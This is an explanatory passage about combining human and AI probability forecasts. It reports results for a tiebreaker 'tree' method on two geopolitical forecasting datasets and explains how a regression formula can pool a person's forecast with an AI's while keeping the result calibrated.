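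Berger and colleagues applied the tree to existing data, including two sets of geopolitical forecasts. The first, from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, had 111 people, 52 questions and a statistical model. The second, from ForecastBench, had 500 people, 422 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The tree was more accurate than a vote of three people by 10.4 points on the first set and 4.5 points on the second. This was partly because people's answers were more similar to one another than to the machine's, so the machine added more to the first person's answer than another human would.

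The tree was less accurate than the machine alone in all six sets that the paper covers. According to the formula, the tree beats both the machine and the people only if their errors are nearly independent and the machine is only slightly better than the people. AI forecasters are now close to the best humans, so a tiebreaker from the general public would overrule good forecasts more often than it would correct bad ones. The remaining argument for the tree is accountability, since at least one person has endorsed every decision. Because the paper converts all the forecasts to yes or no, its results can't show whether anyone's probabilities were calibrated.

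Pooling by formula keeps both forecasts as probabilities. Someone records each user's probability, the AI's forecast and the outcome over many past cases, then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the two numbers. The regression's forecasts are roughly calibrated almost by construction, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. If a user's 50% has never carried information, the formula returns the AI's forecast. If a user says 95% but is right only 70% of the time, and the AI independently forecasts 80%, the formula returns about 90%, whereas multiplying the stated odds would give nearly 99%.

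Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the answers their participants gave while seeing the AI's forecast. It classified 75.3% of statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for the participants, so at least 7.7% of the participants' errors came from combining the evidence badly. But the formula did no better than letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about.

A formula that pools a person's forecast with an AI's can be calibrated while the person isn't. If the person says 95% and the formula gives 90%, an organization that acts on the 90% benefits, but the person still believes 95%. Showing them the 90% only gives them another forecast to weigh. People who learn that the formula discounts their answers may also start to exaggerate them, and a formula fitted to honest answers would then be miscalibrated.
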